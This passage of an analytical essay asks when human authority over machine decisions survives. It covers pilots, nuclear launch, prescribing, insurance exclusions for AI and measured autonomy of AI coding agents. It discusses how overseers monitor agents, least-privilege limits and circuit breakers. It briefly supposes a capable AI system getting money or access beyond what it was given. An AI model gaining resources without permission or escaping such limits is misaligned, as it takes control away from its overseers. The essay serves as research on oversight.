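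| Operators on London's Underground | Not in the old tunnels as they are | Partly; the train drives itself between stations | Yes | Fails |
| Maven's targets | Not on the published figures | Disputed | Too early to say | Fails so far |
| Cigna's denials | No | No | The rule lasted, but only on paper | Fails |
| Ships' defensive guns | Yes, for speed | Often not | There was hardly a limit to begin with | Fails |

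The French Open refutes the strong form of the coupling claim, which allows no exceptions. It is not a very satisfying counterexample, because a wrong call loses a player only a point and the organizers could reverse the policy next year. Baseball's umpires kept final authority over calls for longer, but they gave up part of it in 2026, as the delayed form of the claim predicts.

The cockpit is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Two pilots do make the decisions, and the rule requiring two has survived decades of better automation. But nobody has built an aircraft that clearly needs only one, so the rule's survival so far is compatible with both sides of the argument. It would become a proper counterexample if a manufacturer built such an aircraft and regulators still required two pilots.

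Nuclear launch is harder to classify. Soviet leaders reportedly rejected a fully automatic Perimeter that their engineers could have built. The engineers could have made a machine that launched when its sensors reported an attack, but that doesn't show it would have been reliable enough to stay silent through every false alarm, and there were no nuclear attacks to test it on.

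## Which conditions kept humans in charge?

A machine's limited ability is not enough to keep people in charge. Cigna let a program that only compared codes decide claims that the law required doctors to decide. People kept the decision in cockpits, nuclear launch and prescribing. These fields share several features that might explain why, but those features explain little if the fields that lost their limits on machine authority had them too.

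Suppose that people once made some decision in 100 fields and still make it in 20, and that 80% of the fields in each group have a strong union. A researcher who studied only the 20 fields would find unions in 16 of them and might conclude that unions keep humans in charge. But 64 of the other 80 fields, the same share, would also have unions. Testing any condition therefore requires looking at the fields where machines took over the decision as well. Those fields are easy to miss because people forget that a person ever made the decision. For example, few drivers think of a traffic light as a machine that replaced a police officer.

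### A decision that somebody can see

A rule is easier to enforce when it applies to an event that leaves a record. A pharmacist can see whether a prescription carries a prescriber's name, and an inspector can check it later. The two-pilot rule is even easier to enforce because checking it only requires counting the people in the cockpit. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a law requiring a signature for each would be impractical. Doctors kept control of the prescription while the pump took over adjusting the doses.

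Tennis is the exception. Line calls are about as visible as decisions can be, yet machines took them over at most tournaments. Visibility probably helped machines replace the officials, because replays let everyone count the officials' mistakes. Cigna's doctors left a visible signature on each denial, but it did not show whether they had opened the file. People can enforce a cap on a machine's authority when decisions are visible, but visibility doesn't give them a reason to want a cap.

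### A human who is worth the wait

People are more willing to keep a human reviewer when the reviewer's wage and the delay are small compared with the harm a mistake could do. If a second pilot costs an airline $300 an hour on a flight with 150 passengers, that is $2 an hour per passenger for someone who can take over when the captain collapses. Paying a lift attendant became much less worthwhile once passengers could safely press the button themselves. When a warship has only seconds to stop a missile, nobody can review the decision in time.

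Nuclear launch fits the pattern, at least for the largest powers. Each minute spent checking a warning uses up much of the president's time to decide, but these countries lose little by waiting because their hidden submarines could still retaliate after an attack.

New York's taxis are a better exception. State law requires a human driver, even though the driver's pay is a large part of the cost of a ride and Waymo's record elsewhere suggests that a driver does not make the ride safer. This shows that an expensive human can stay if the companies that pay for the human don't make that decision.

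### An authority that can refuse

An airline that wants a smaller crew has to show that the change is safe, whereas in most industries a firm may do whatever no rule forbids, and objectors have to show that it causes harm. This burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing, as it was for the planned cockpit systems that Rutten and colleagues could not assess. AIN (2025) reported that their negative result was expected, since EASA's January 2025 plan had already made clear that cockpits would have to change first.

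A burden of proof protects the human only until somebody meets it. Flight engineers had similar protection and lost it once two-pilot jets had flown safely for some fifteen years.

Officials can also loosen regulation. Utah waived its rules to make care easier to get, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

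A limit on machine authority can last without an outside body to enforce it, as it has for nuclear launch in the United States. No regulator can stop a president who wants to change how the launch system works, and Congress has not yet banned automatic launch.

### Licences and unions

People who could lose their licence for approving a bad decision have a reason to check it before signing. This probably helps explain why prescribing stayed with clinicians. But being licensed didn't keep flight engineers in the cockpit. A licence also encourages care only if its holder thinks they could lose it, and Cigna's doctors, who were licensed too, mostly escaped blame.

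An organised profession can use strikes, contracts and lobbying to make its members hard to remove. AFM.aero (2025) wrote that EASA paused its work on single-pilot airliners "following strong opposition from labor unions". That opposition was real, but EASA gave safety reasons that its own study supports, so it might well have paused anyway.

The caps that did not last make unions look like a weaker safeguard. American pilots threatened to strike and still lost the third crew member, and the strike by New York's lift attendants probably hastened their replacement. Launch officers, who have no union, kept their role.

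Employers can also support automation. Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to suspend its first AI prescribing pilot, but two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have since joined the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Unions seem to have more influence over the timing and terms of a change than over whether it happens. In Paris, for example, the drivers on metro Line 1 got other jobs before the line became driverless.

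### Rivals who gain nothing

A firm that pays for human review is at a disadvantage against a rival that does not, unless the same rule binds both or the rival gains nothing by removing the human. Airlines are bound by the same rule. Nuclear powers with hidden submarines gain nothing by removing humans from launch decisions, because the submarines could still retaliate after a first strike. Neither condition applied to building owners, so each could save the wages of lift attendants while competitors still paid theirs.

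A rule that applies to all competitors helps keep humans in charge only if somebody enforces it. In a state that requires medical review, all health insurers face the same law, but a competitor cannot see how long Cigna's doctors spend on a claim. A common rule can also remove humans everywhere at once, as when the ATP replaced the line judges at every tournament that still used them.

### Fear, and the belief that a person should decide

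Public dread can keep limits on a machine's authority in place even if the machine works well. Some people fear that the machine will fail, while others think a person should decide no matter how well it works.

Fear of a machine tends to fade as people use it without harm, as happened with automatic lifts. Fear of a pilotless airliner cannot fade this way because nobody can fly in one.

The belief that a person should decide does not depend on the machine's error rate, so better machines should not weaken it much. Senator Slotkin's case for a ban on AI launch decisions rests on this belief, as does part of people's affection for umpires. People can still set the belief aside when the consequences of acting on it are too severe. Many think that a human should make every decision to kill, but navies put automatic guns on their ships because they would otherwise have lost them.

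### The cases side by side

The table scores each case on the seven conditions, as things stood when the cap fell or as they stand now.

| Case | Visible decision | Cheap, fast human | Burden of proof on machine | Licensed, liable person | Organised profession | Rivals bound, or no gain | Dread or principle | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two airline pilots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |
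| Nuclear launch | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Prescribing outside Utah | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Line judges, French Open | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Taxi drivers, New York | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Held so far |
| Flight engineers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fell |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Loosening |
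| Line judges, most other tournaments | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Fell |
| Taxi drivers, Arizona | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Fell |
| Lift attendants | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Fell |
| Ships' defensive guns | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Hardly existed |
| Cigna's denials | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Fell in practice |

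These scores are rough, and anyone who assigns them already knows how each case turned out. The seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, so twelve hand-picked cases cannot show how much each condition matters.

In all five cases where human authority survived, rivals were either bound by the same rule or had nothing to gain from removing the human. No other condition was clearly met in all five. This fits the idea that competition usually pushes humans out. But the result is partly circular, because a legal cap that survives, like the one on New York's taxis, binds every competitor by definition. The French Open and nuclear launch are better evidence, because no law forces the organisers or the governments to keep a human, and they still gain little by dropping one. However, flight engineers and most line judges lost their places even though this condition was met.

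Comparing similar cases is more informative than counting. The second pilot and the flight engineer had nearly the same protections, but the engineer left once the regulator had evidence that two people were enough. Line judges do the same work in Paris as they did in London, but the French federation values them more and has doubts about the machine on clay. Waymo's cars could presumably learn New York's streets as they learned Phoenix's, but New York's legislature will not let them drive without a human driver. Utah's doctors have the same training and licences as those in neighbouring states, but Utah's officials chose to waive the rules.

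In all four comparisons, humans stayed in charge unless someone with the power to refuse the change was persuaded to accept it. Unions, licences and public fear probably matter mainly because they make that person harder to persuade.

### What the human is worth to a firm

A firm that has a choice will compare what the human costs with what the human saves. The following model is only an illustration. The firm keeps the human when

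*c* + *d* < (*pm* − *ph*) × *L* + *F*.

Here *c* is the cost of the review and *d* is the cost of the delay. The chance of an error is *pm* when the machine works alone and *ph* when it works with a human. *L* is the firm's loss from each error, and *F* is the penalty it can expect for acting without a human, including fines and the loss of licences, customers and insurance.

Suppose review and delay together cost $5 per decision, the human prevents one error in every 100,000 decisions, and each error costs the firm $500,000. The human then saves the firm an average of $5 per decision ($500,000 ÷ 100,000). If *F* is zero, the firm is indifferent between keeping and dropping the human.

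If the machine improves until the human makes no difference to the error rate, the firm will pay $5 to keep the human only if *F* is more than $5. If the machine improves further, so that involving a human adds one error per 100,000 decisions, *F* has to exceed $10.

A reviewer can add errors by rejecting proposals that were right. With *q* again as the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches, let *r* be the share of its correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Then

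*pm* − *ph* = *pm* × *q* − (1 − *pm*) × *r*.

A reviewer might catch half of a machine's errors and wrongly overrule one in 10,000 of its good proposals. That reviewer improves the results only while the machine errs more than about once in 5,000 proposals. Once the machine errs less often than that, the reviewer does more harm than good, even if they are as skilled as before, because there are fewer errors left to catch.

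Liability for harm therefore gives the firm a reason to keep the human only while the human reduces errors. After that, a higher *L* gives the firm a stronger reason to remove the human, and only *F* keeps the cap in place. Licensing laws, custom and the threat of losing insurance can all contribute to *F*. A firm that faced a $100,000 fine, with a one in 20,000 chance of being caught each time, would count it as $5 per decision. For an airline, *F* is in effect unlimited, because it is not allowed to take off with only one pilot.

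The calculation treats a wrong refusal as equally harmful as a wrong approval. That is roughly true of a line call but far from true of a nuclear launch. If a wrong refusal does much less harm than a wrong approval, the human stays useful for much longer as the machine improves.

*L* also counts only the harm that the firm pays for. Doctronic's original terms limited damages to $200 for a patient who paid $4. If a physician's review had prevented one error in 100,000 renewals, it would have saved the company a fifth of a cent per renewal, however badly the error hurt the patient. A wrongful denial at Cigna usually saved the company money, since few patients appealed. Both companies therefore had a financial reason to skip the doctor's review even if the machine was no better than a doctor.

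The model is also too simple in assuming that firms know both error rates. Firms usually do not know these rates when errors are rare, so a cautious firm might keep the human for years after the machine had become better.

### When malpractice law favours the machine

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that liability would eventually push doctors out of diagnosis. They argued that once a machine is demonstrably better at diagnosing some disease, courts will treat using it as part of competent care, and a hospital that relies on human diagnosis alone will be open to lawsuits.

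At first a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different kinds of mistakes. As the machine improves, more of the doctor's corrections make the result worse, and overriding the machine becomes a legal risk. Froomkin and colleagues add that a cheap enough machine could push doctors out even without lawsuits.

Froomkin and colleagues do not welcome this, even though patients would get better diagnoses at first. Hospitals would train fewer specialists, who produce much of the data that later machines learn from. If a machine always misread a certain set of symptoms and everyone treated patients accordingly, there would be no record of a different diagnosis leading to a better result, and so no data to correct the error. They call this a diagnostic monoculture.

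Their remedy is to make meaningful participation by a physician part of the legal standard of care, which raises *F* in the model. They admit this would be expensive, because patients or insurers would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor.

Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that better statistics alone would not oblige doctors to follow a machine. Doctors would have a duty to rely on AI only if institutions had endorsed the system and it was transparent enough for them to make informed judgements about individual patients. That would protect a doctor who refused to defer to an opaque program. But it might only delay the outcome that Froomkin and colleagues fear, since a hospital that could save money would have a strong reason to endorse a good system. Courts have decided too little about medical AI to show who is right.

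Malpractice insurance currently favours keeping a doctor involved. In October 2025, The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, had no exclusion for AI and would still defend a physician if AI had played a role in a claim, according to its chief operating officer (Medical Economics, 2025). Other insurers were adding special terms for practices that relied heavily on AI, and some of these terms distinguished between FDA-approved and experimental tools. A doctor who uses AI can therefore often keep ordinary cover, while a company whose AI acts alone needs a new kind of policy, such as Doctronic's, which covers the AI itself.

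### What liability insurers did about AI

Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI by default, because the policies did not mention it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. They are now moving faster to do something similar with AI.

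In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it called an absolute AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. That November, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports the companies' warning that chatbots and AI agents could expose them to billions of dollars in claims.

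In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The second removes only that last category, and the third applies to injury or damage from a company's products and finished work.

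By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from coverage, according to a report by The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that applied, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests (PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

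An insurer can have an exclusion approved without using it. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted the new forms. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected them to spread quickly, but noted that a strict exclusion makes a policy less attractive and that some insurers might charge extra to cover the risk instead. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their policies.

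Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI even if it makes no more mistakes than people, because one fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a person who has a 1% chance of causing a claim this year. An insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than twenty. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same program, which has a 1% chance of a fault that affects every one of them. The average is still ten claims, but in a bad year there are 1,000. Lyons gives the example of a factory's vision system that passes an entire defective production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

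Rising litigation gives insurers another reason. AI-related lawsuits grew nearly elevenfold from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher quoted in Insurance Journal. But most concern matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders, and few seem to involve a machine that acted without human approval.

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States and says that it is "regulating by withdrawal". It argues that many businesses cannot carry on an activity they cannot insure. This probably overstates insurers' power for now, since many companies seem to be using AI without knowing whether their insurance covers it.

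The exclusions are also a poor way to keep humans in charge, because they depend on whether a company used AI rather than on who made the decision. Verisk's summary of the three forms mentions no exception for work that a person has checked. Berkley's exclusion extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI, so a company sued by customers for supervising its AI badly might have no cover. In the model, a company without cover bears more of *L* itself, so a human reviewer helps it more while the reviewer reduces errors but harms it more once the machine does better alone. The exclusions would add to *F* only if having a human reviewer allowed a company to keep its cover.

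Courts may narrow the AI exclusions. Lyons expects disputes over what "arising out of" generative AI means, and McMullin knew of no leading case yet. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by selling insurance, which may influence his view, but customers do need to know what their policies cover.

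Where insurers have good data, they can favour the machine. Swiss Re's study with Waymo used over 500,000 claims to estimate how many claims human drivers would have had over the 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars drove. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports that Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected from human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with 26. Two is a small number, but even seven would have been far fewer than 26. An insurer that trusted these figures would want the machine to drive instead of a human.

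In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade began cutting its per-mile price by about half when a Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is on (Bloomberg Law, *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use*, 2026). Lemonade's co-founder said that driving with the software was about twice as safe for the average driver, but gave no details of the Tesla data behind this claim (ProgramBusiness, *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*). The software is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, so the discount rewards a human and a machine working together. If an insurer offered the same discount for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, insurance would start to give owners a financial reason to remove the human.

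Insurers could make human approval a condition of cover. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* found early signs that some insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering a policy, but people in the industry expected standard approaches to take some time. An article on the OECD's AI site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, urges insurers to reward good practice rather than exclude AI altogether.

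An insurer's standard of good practice need not involve a person. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that announced $10 million in funding in October 2026. Harbor plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. If software can block bad decisions well enough to satisfy an insurer, a company could get its cover back without hiring a reviewer.

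## Do those conditions hold for AI?

Most of the seven conditions hold for AI in licensed work such as medicine. They hold less well in software and office work, and least well inside the companies that build AI, which have the most capable systems and use them first. The scores below are as rough as those for the older cases.

| Condition | Licensed fields | Software and office work | Inside AI companies |
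|---|---|---|---|
| Visible decision | Yes | Partly; logs exist, but few people read every step | Mostly to the company alone |
| Cheap, fast human | Partly | Partly, and less so on long tasks | Less and less |
| Burden of proof on machine | Usually | No | Only under the company's own policy |
| Licensed, liable person | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Organised profession | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Rivals bound, or no gain | Mostly | No | No |
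| Dread or principle | Partly | Little | Partly |

### AI in licensed work

A hospital that replaces an old prescribing program with the newest language model still needs a clinician's name on the prescription. Licensing rules cover the act of prescribing, whatever software the clinician uses, so a better model does not loosen them. Competing hospitals in the same state must follow the same rules.

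The older cases showed two weaknesses in this protection. Officials can waive the rules, as Utah did, and a signature can hide the fact that nobody exercised any judgement, as it did at Cigna. General-purpose AI adds a third, because patients can use it without a clinician's approval. Doctors could use MYCIN only if a hospital installed it, but anybody can ask a chatbot whether to stop taking a drug and act on the answer at once. Licensing restricts who can prescribe the drug, but patients can let a machine make many of the related decisions.

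### Why ordinary limits might be enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic new policies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades to appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor start with how slowly institutions adopt AI where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 ways institutions use machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testers do not foresee. For example, the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis,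 a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests its predictions partly reflected what doctors had already worked out.

This lag may not be a cap. Institutions may have kept the old methods because newer ones predict individual behaviour little better. If so, they were not holding back a more capable machine, and Epic's tool was certainly not a more capable machine.

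Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about competition than many people who write about AI risk do. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people bore much of the cost of the accidents. They stopped when regulation made them bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in driverless cars, where Waymo was the most careful company and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its permits and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused the difference. It probably helped, but the evidence comes from a handful of companies, and Waymo also had Google's money.

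They admit that social media went differently from cars. When a car hits somebody, people know which company to blame, but researchers still disagree about what harm a recommendation algorithm does. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble cars in this respect, and others social media.

Making firms pay for accidents also gives them a reason to use safe machines, but under the cost model it gives them a reason to keep human reviewers only while those reviewers reduce errors.

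### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, the ability to change its environment. Many people fear that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that humans will then lose control of them. Researchers who consider this gain in power unavoidable try to align the systems' goals with people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it. They accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can limit what a capable system is allowed to affect.

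They prefer that people do this through audits before and during use, and through monitoring that calls a person in when something looks wrong, rather than by approving every action. In most settings, they argue, step-by-step approval gives up much of the benefit of automation, so either people approve actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They also adopt the computer security principle of least privilege, under which a system can reach only the data and tools its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, or build in a circuit breaker that halts the system when it crosses a safety limit.

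This is a large concession to the coupling claim. Two of the best-known sceptics about runaway AI also expect humans to move from in the loop, where the system waits for their approval, to on the loop, where they monitor a system that acts by itself and so has more autonomy. Limited permissions would still cap what the machine can reach, but they would not require a human to make each decision.

The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a concern that needs its own deeper analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about accidents in civilian life, but it means their optimism about arms races does not extend to weapons, where it is hardest to hold rivals to a common rule.

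### What the critics say

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, accepts much of the argument about slow adoption but denies that it shows AI to be normal. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not evidence about the technology itself or about what the world will look like in 50 years. This is only partly an objection to the argument about caps, because caps also depend on institutions. The point about the long term is stronger, since a limit that exists only because hospitals are slow to change will disappear when they catch up.

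The response also disputes the distinction between capability and power. It argues that powerful people are often not the cleverest but hire clever people, and that AI systems could hire both people and other AI systems. That may be true, but an AI system can hire only if somebody gives it money or it gets money without permission. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether least privilege will work against a very capable system. Aviation and medicine offer little evidence on that, because an autopilot, for example, does not look for ways to get more access than its designers gave it.

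The critics' best evidence against relying on human reviewers comes from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of a human and a computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human added nothing after about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human in such a team can now do little better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that speed does not explain the gap in predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

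If more kinds of work turn out like chess, human reviewers' corrections in those fields will eventually do more harm than good. But chess players learn who won within hours, while a hospital may need years to learn whether doctors help their patients by overruling a program. Until it knows, the hospital can reasonably keep letting doctors overrule the program.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They base their optimism about misuse on better defences instead. A rule that keeps AI from prescribing drugs in a hospital does not stop someone from using AI to break into the hospital's computers.

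### How the predictions have fared

As of late 2026, the prediction of slow adoption in high-stakes work looks mostly right for licensed fields. Airliners still carry two pilots, and clinicians still approve nearly all prescriptions. Utah's trial programs are a small exception.

The essay was much less accurate about software. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. A year later, AI had written about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is half of an ordinary working week. The figures are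 not directly comparable, because these are the keenest users in the field that has adopted AI fastest.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already false or soon to be. If AI became clearly better at forecasting, people would find it harder to justify overruling it in fields such as intelligence and insurance. If it also became better at persuasion, a person's approval would be weaker evidence that they had made the decision themselves.

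They also expected AI research to be automated gradually, without a single moment at which AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the idea of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, and gave such self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The "unless and until" qualification is sensible, but it makes the prediction depend on what happens inside a few companies, where the ordinary limits on machines are weakest.

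### Agents in software and office work

Nobody needs a licence to write software, answer customers' emails or build a spreadsheet, so nobody risks losing one by letting an AI agent do the work. An employer who wants to stop checking the agent's work does not have to prove to a regulator that this is safe. Few of the workers have a strong union. A firm that removes a slow approval step gains on its rivals. People also feel little dread about this kind of work, since most do not mind whether a person or an AI fixed a bug.

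The remaining limits come mainly from employers' own rules and from product design. Claude Code, for example, asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. Users can remove this limit in seconds, so what they do with it is a good test of the coupling claim.

Anthropic published the most detailed evidence on this in February 2026, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The researchers used two sources. In Claude Code they could follow whole sessions, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The other source was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that thousands of other customers had built on Claude, but they could see each action only in isolation. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

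The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed. The longest stretches grew quickly. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

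Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

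The comparison has two weaknesses. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The default setting also exaggerates the shift, since everyone begins with manual approval and some people change it just because they find it annoying.

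In the wider sample, 73% of tool calls seemed to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a human who was not there, but some customers may also check an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The share of irreversible actions is low partly because almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake.

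Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of steps. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but an agent that finds security flaws can do more damage than one that edits a line of code, and people seem to have supervised the first kind less.

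Claude limited its own autonomy to some extent. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains it to do this. Such a limit lasts only as long as the developer wants it, and customers who dislike questions may prefer a rival's agent that asks fewer.

Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action an AI agent takes, because the requirement would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not sell them, reached much the same one.

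### A lag and a trend

Anthropic concluded from these data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The main evidence is that the longest stretches of work grew steadily between model releases. If users had given each model all the autonomy it could handle, these stretches should have jumped in length whenever a better model came out. The steady growth suggests that people were getting used to what the models could already do.

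Another piece of evidence is weaker. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Hardly any uninterrupted stretch in Claude Code lasted even one hour. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, and a model may do the same work in minutes. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

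An overhang counts against the idea that autonomy rises in step with capability, but it fits the delayed form of the coupling claim. The agents' longest stretches of work nearly doubled in about three months, and users gave up manual approval as they gained experience. If people had capped the agents' autonomy, it would have stayed flat while the models improved. No law, licence or union prevented this rise, so it is what one would expect where the conditions for a cap are missing.

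The data cannot show whether the gap is closing, because autonomy can rise quickly and still fall further behind capability. Finding out would require good measurements of both. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that more people use agents, but not that they supervise them less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models in November 2026 and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities useful for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

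The trend may also be slower outside software. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but checking a legal argument or a diagnosis can take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic's researchers give this as a reason trust might grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance. Trust could instead grow faster in an office where nobody has time to check, because people there would not find the errors.

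### AI research inside AI companies

An AI company decides how much freedom to give its own systems, and it gains the most from giving them a lot. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Autonomy and capability rose together, as expected under the coupling claim.

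The best outside evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

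METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

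Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. The full evidence may be stronger than the public part, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of it.

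A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in what each researcher gets done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimated how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the company's methods use that power. If better methods supplied between half and two thirds of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened this range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

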